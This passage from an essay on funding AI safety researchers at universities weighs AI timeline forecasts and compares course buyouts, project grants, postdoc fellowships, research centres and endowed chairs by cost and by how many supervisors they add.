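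On the shortest forecasts that is far too late, because AI would overtake human researchers while the donor's department was still reading applications. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress down. They define it roughly as the point at which a company would rather keep its AI researchers than a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

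Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI causes perhaps 80% of the speed-up. They wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that these would change the conclusion. In August, the one among them who expected this milestone soonest gave only even odds of reaching it before 2029. The forecast has changed a lot in three months and could change again, in either direction.

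Other forecasts leave more time. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, when the professor's first students would barely have begun. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, said in January that AI would probably become smarter than people in the next few decades, which could leave time for several generations of students. Krueger thought in 2021 that academia was the clear choice if advanced AI was more than five to ten years away. He was about to start, so the threshold should be about two years higher for a post that begins two years after the gift.

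A donor can weigh several forecasts. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that human supervisors will still matter in the 2030s. A professorship that helps only in that case has to do four times as much good there to match an option that is equally useful in every case. It might, because a professor can train students for decades. But she would need a fairly strong belief that AI progress will be slow, or that efforts to slow it will succeed, to put most of her money into new professorships.

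### Faster ways to add supervision

Research managers can start within months, and the older pipeline interviews describe an early version of such help. Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentored 14 people while another organisation, SERI, handled the interviews and logistics. He first gave each person half an hour a week, then halved the group and gave each person an hour, so his total stayed at seven hours a week. Fourteen people is more than twice the six students assumed for a professor, but half an hour a week for a few months is a poor substitute for a PhD.

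New organisations could also hire people sooner than a university could appoint a professor. *There should be more AI safety orgs*, written during a hiring round at Apollo Research, estimated that the applicants from that round alone could staff a handful of new organisations. Those organisations would still need someone to lead the research. A founder who leaves an existing team creates a gap there, just as a new professor would, at least until the team finds a replacement. The case for new organisations is strongest when the founder wasn't already supervising, or when growth at the old employer had stalled.

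The Counterfactual proposes hiring senior researchers away from work on making AI more capable, with packages of $500,000 to $1 million a year. If each supervised four people, each place would cost $125,000 to $250,000 a year. Almost all the places would be new, because such recruits have usually not been supervising safety researchers. But like professors from another field, they would have to learn which safety problems matter. The essay also offers no evidence on how many would accept.

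*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that a week of reading and a weekend workshop could retrain mid-career professionals, mainly for communications, operations and management roles. This seems far too little training for someone who will choose research projects. It is more plausible for a research manager, who can leave that choice to a scientist.

A faster option is for a donor to pay for a course buyout, which releases a professor from teaching to do research. A professor who already works on safety could use the time to take on another student at the next round of admissions. The university would not need to search for a new appointee, and no other institution would lose a supervisor.

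## How posts have been paid for, and with what results

Funders have supported safety researchers at universities in many ways, from buying a few months of one professor's time to endowing a permanent chair. The options differ in who chooses the researcher and in what keeps that person working on safety. A funder who gives a small grant to a named professor chooses the researcher and can stop paying if the work moves away from safety. The university chooses who holds an endowed chair, and it keeps the money even if the professor's interests change.

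### Grants to named professors

Course buyouts, one of the cheapest options, have been funded at least once in AI safety recently. In April 2025 Coefficient Giving, then Open Philanthropy, recommended a $94,600 grant to Johns Hopkins University for Anqi Liu, a professor there. (The date comes from Longterm Wiki's grant record *Johns Hopkins University — Course Buyouts*.) According to Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of the grantmaker's spending, the buyouts would let Liu "explore and prepare for" safety work. The grant also covered a safety retreat for her and her PhD students.

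This gave Liu time to learn the subject, which partly answers the worry that professors from other fields can't teach it. If she switches to AI safety, the field gains a supervisor who already has a post and a group. But the published description doesn't commit her to anything after the buyouts end, and there appears to be no public evaluation. At this price, a funder can afford to support some professors who don't switch.

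Open Philanthropy at first spent even less on Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. Good Ventures records a $25,000 grant for the time he would spend on Open Philanthropy's enquiries while it decided whether to support his research group. He received a larger grant in 2017 and another $1.5 million over three years in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* quotes the funder's hope that the 2021 grant would help to "build a pipeline for younger researchers". The renewal suggests that the funder was satisfied, but it is weak evidence about the pipeline, because the grant descriptions don't give the number of Liang's students who went on to work in safety.

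Other grants pay for equipment or general research. Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory at Berkeley received $2.59 million over three years for computing in May 2025 (Good Ventures, *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research*). The grant helps with a shortage of computing, one of the main reasons professors leave for companies. Open Philanthropy also recommended $342,645 for Lionel Levine's alignment research at Cornell, and Good Ventures lists $885,000 over two years for research and field-building led by Christian Tarsney and Brad Knox at the University of Texas at Austin. Professors at Ohio State have received more than $800,000 from Coefficient Giving, and three of them shared $500,000 from the science funder Schmidt Sciences (Ohio State University, *Event Recap*, 2026).

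The university usually keeps paying the professor's salary, so a modest grant can support a whole research group. The grant creates more places for junior researchers only if the professor moves into safety or takes on more people than before. The funder influences the professor mainly through the prospect of another grant.

### Project grants

A funder can also choose a proposal and accept whoever submitted it. The UK's AI Security Institute did this with the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. Total funding has reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 of all applications, and the average award was around £450,000.

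The Alignment Project keeps unusually tight control over the work it funds. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving their proposals with an assigned expert. A panel that excludes those experts then assesses the proposals, and each funder may also score them by its own criteria. The institute normally pays successful applicants monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and it reviews a final report. These conditions keep the project focused on alignment, but the researcher is free to return to other subjects when it ends.

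Some of the winners are established professors from other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are trying to make the results of AI training more predictable. Professors like these could supervise safety students without leaving a gap in an existing safety team. It is not yet known whether they will, because the projects are recent. Some of the money went outside universities, for example to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

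The UK AI Security Institute first said that a second funding round would open in the summer. *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A professor who admits a PhD student for five years can't count on this kind of funding lasting until the student graduates.

A 2025 call for proposals came closer to paying for new supervisors. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* set aside roughly $40 million for technical safety research, with most projects expected to last six months to two years. It also offered "academic start-up packages" to new professors and people still on the academic job market. Start-up money pays for the equipment, students and staff of a new laboratory. The funder chooses which recruits to support, but the university still makes the hires and pays their salaries. A candidate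 who arrives with a package costs the department less, so the offer could also help safety researchers get hired. There appears to be no public record of how many packages the funder awarded or whether the recipients are still in their posts.

### Postdocs

The Future of Life Institute runs the Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship with the Beneficial AI Foundation and selects the fellows. Each fellow receives a stipend of $80,000 a year and a $10,000 fund for research costs such as travel and computing. The research must aim at preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. Making AI systems more capable in general doesn't count, and neither does preventing smaller harms, such as collisions between self-driving cars, unless that work is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk.

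Each fellow must also accept a pledge about later jobs at companies that are racing to build AI at or above human level and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. A fellow who takes a job at such a company within two years of finishing the fellowship, even on its safety team, agrees to donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity that both sides accept. The published wording gives no end date for the donations.

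The pledge is a weaker deterrent than it looks. A fellow who joined one of these companies at $350,000 a year, the lower end of Anthropic's pay for its senior residencies, would donate $175,000 and still keep more than twice the fellowship stipend before tax. The pledge also does little to keep fellows in safety research, because a fellow who left to supervise ten people on one of these companies' safety teams would owe half their pay, while one who left for a hedge fund would owe nothing. These terms make sense if working for these companies does net harm, as the Future of Life Institute believes. A donor who mainly wants more supervisors, and counts those at companies, would not require the pledge.

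The institute names four winners from the classes of 2022 to 2024 and gives host institutions for three of them (Berkeley, MIT and Oxford). It says that fellows across its programmes have joined leading institutions and done important research, but it doesn't list where they went, and its results section for this fellowship is empty. It paused applications in the fall of 2026 and has set no end date for the pause. A list of former fellows' current jobs would already help show whether postdocs become supervisors.

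The Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, advertised two-year postdocs in mathematics for AI safety for 2026, jointly with Principles of Intelligence, a non-profit that brings researchers from other fields into AI safety. The salary was 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year. The work concerns the mathematics of interpretability, for example how a model's behaviour depends on particular pieces of its training data. Mentors include mathematicians and safety researchers, so a postdoc can learn from both. Applications closed at the end of January 2026, so it is too early to know where the postdocs will go afterwards.

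### Research centres

A centre can last longer than a project and support many people, but it usually depends on professors the university already has. In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, the funder expected a centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it. It thought people already in the field might spend more time on it and do better work, and that a well-funded centre at a major university might establish the subject as a normal part of AI research. It also had the impression, from its unfinished study of how new fields form, that successful philanthropists very often funded academic centres.

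Choosing Russell was probably the funder's most important safeguard. It thought he cared more about the risks it had in mind than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of, so it had less need to write safety into the terms of a permanent post and hope that a department would respect them. The seven other researchers it named were already professors, three at Berkeley and the rest at Cornell and Michigan. The grant gave them a reason to spend more time on safety, and its long-term funding would help Russell recruit.

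Russell thought the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and about $7 million a year later on. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so growing that large would require other donors. Open Philanthropy also forecast a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of the funder's technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation. Recording such a forecast is useful, but the grant page doesn't report how it turned out, and spending and reputation are poor measures of how many people the centre trained. CHAI was still attracting safety researchers years later, since it hosted a Buterin fellow from the class of 2022.

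More recent centres have also relied mainly on temporary or existing staff. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* describes a March 2025 grant of about £4.25 million over four years for postgraduates, postdocs and visiting professors. In November 2026, New York State announced a much larger network, the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. Its interim co-director is Jeannette Wing of Columbia (Keswani, 2026, *Jeannette Wing, executive vice president for research, named co-director of AI safety*). More than 80 researchers will take part, but they will stay at their home institutions and use the state's shared computers (Newsroom America, 2026, *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research*). Better computing may persuade some of them to do more safety work, but the network does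 not add 80 new supervisors.

### Endowed chairs

Donors have recently paid for many chairs in AI, at very different prices, and most are for AI in general. SAP, a software company, gave $2 million for one at Irvine (UC Irvine, 2025). Georgetown's cost $13.7 million, and the university was searching for a new professor it hoped would start in fall 2026 (Barone, 2025, *$13.7M gift establishes endowed Computer Science chair focused on artificial intelligence*). Google and the University of Toronto each contributed $10 million for Toronto's Hinton Chair (University of Toronto, *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*). That chair is named after Geoffrey Hinton, who is well known for his warnings about AI, but it isn't reserved for safety.

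Two other general chairs went to people the universities already employed, so neither appointment by itself added a supervisor. The University of Washington's *$10 million gift from Charles and Lisa Simonyi establishes AI@UW* (2025) names Noah Smith, who already held a professorship in machine learning there, as the first holder of the university's new chair. The Ashall professorship, which the University of Oxford (2024) created for the foundations of AI, went to Michael Wooldridge, who was already in its computer science department.

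Gillian Hadfield is the Bloomberg Distinguished Professor of AI Alignment and Governance at Johns Hopkins, according to Vector Institute's *Gillian K. Hadfield*. The money for her chair comes from a general programme that Michael Bloomberg began in 2013 with a gift of $350 million. *Bloomberg Distinguished Professorships* says the original plan was to appoint 50 professors, 40 of them recruited from elsewhere, and to select them on their records in research, teaching, service and leadership. Those criteria don't reserve a post for alignment, so the next holder of Hadfield's chair could work on something else.

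Gillian Hadfield's appointment probably moved a supervisor from one university to another, since Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists her as on leave from Toronto. She also works part-time as a visiting researcher at Google, according to her website.

Chairs can also be temporary. The Cyprus Mail's *XM funds ten year artificial intelligence chair at University of Cyprus* (2026) reports that the broker XM is paying more than €1 million for a ten-year AI chair at the University of Cyprus. That is about €100,000 a year, a little more than a Buterin fellow costs. Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, appoints its director and the holder of its chair for five years at a time. University of Toronto's *AI safety, cybersecurity experts take on key roles at Schwartz Reisman Institute* quotes one of the appointees, David Lie, who wants to make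 Toronto the main place in Canada for AI safety research. Hadfield was the first to hold the chair, and Roger Grosse of Anthropic's alignment team holds it now.

### Who should choose the professor

In March 2022, in a reply to *The role of academia in AI Safety*, Steven Byrnes warned that a university would relabel its existing work as safety. He said a donor could instead fund the projects of professors such as Steinhardt and Russell, and both have received such grants. His prediction about chairs has not yet been well tested, because no donor clearly reserved any of the chairs above for safety. Toronto gave a chair in technology and society to two people who work on alignment, which is some evidence against him. But Toronto already employed Grosse, so his appointment did not create a new supervisor.

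Under one counter-proposal, an outside organisation would choose a researcher and pay for the post, and the department could veto the choice. The department would treat the researcher as one of its own, but without teaching or administrative duties. This would solve the relabelling problem at the start, because the donor's organisation would know whom it was funding.

Many academics would object to giving outsiders so much say in hiring. A critic of the proposal pointed to the controversies over posts that the Koch Foundation, which supports free-market research, has funded at American universities. He added that the university's own research interests could still take over such a scheme. He preferred to have sympathetic professors lead the hiring from inside, or to start new schools. The proposer partly agreed, and suggested letting researchers hired this way advise PhD students and run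 groups but not vote on future hires. That restriction makes sense, but it might not satisfy a department that wants to choose its own members.

Start-up packages avoid most of this conflict. The department makes an ordinary appointment, and the funder decides afterwards, or while the candidate is still applying, whether to pay for the research. The funder can't guarantee that a safety researcher gets the job, but it doesn't pay for someone it wouldn't have chosen. For a donor worried about relabelling, this looks better than endowing a chair and relying on its title.

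### What the same money would buy

At a yearly payout of 4.5%, Georgetown's $13.7 million would give the chair about $617,000 a year. If the professor's salary and benefits took $350,000, the remaining $267,000 would pay for almost three postdocs at $90,000 each, which is the Buterin stipend plus the research fund.

If spent entirely on postdocs at that rate, the gift would fund about 152 years of work before overheads, which are what a university charges for buildings and administration. Open Philanthropy has had a general policy of paying universities no more than 10% of direct costs for overheads. The gift would fund 138 postdoc-years with overheads at 10%, but only 101 at 50%.

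| Use of $13.7 million | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Endowed chair, 4.5% payout | About $617,000 a year, indefinitely |
| Posts funded for ten years, ignoring investment returns | $1.37 million a year |
| Postdocs at $90,000 a year, before overheads | About 152 postdoc-years |
| Grants the size of the Johns Hopkins buyout | About 145 |
| Grants the size of CHAI's first one | About 2.5 |

The postdocs would need supervision, which makes them less of a bargain than they look. Spread over ten years, 152 postdoc-years is about 15 postdocs at a time, enough to fill almost four supervisors' groups if each supervisor can guide four people. A new professor would make room for more juniors. The money is therefore better spent on postdocs where good mentors have free places. Otherwise the chair is better, provided the university appoints someone who can teach safety research.

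An endowment takes about 22 years to pay out as much as the donor put in. A donor who doubts that human supervisors will matter for that long could fund a post for ten years instead. At $617,000 a year, the Georgetown gift would pay for two professors and their groups for a decade, with some money left over. But strong candidates may prefer a permanent job elsewhere unless the university promises to keep the professors after the ten years end.

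Large funders could afford permanent chairs. Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million over two years to Kairos, a non-profit that supports university AI safety groups and other programmes for newcomers. Three chairs at Georgetown's price would cost $41.1 million.
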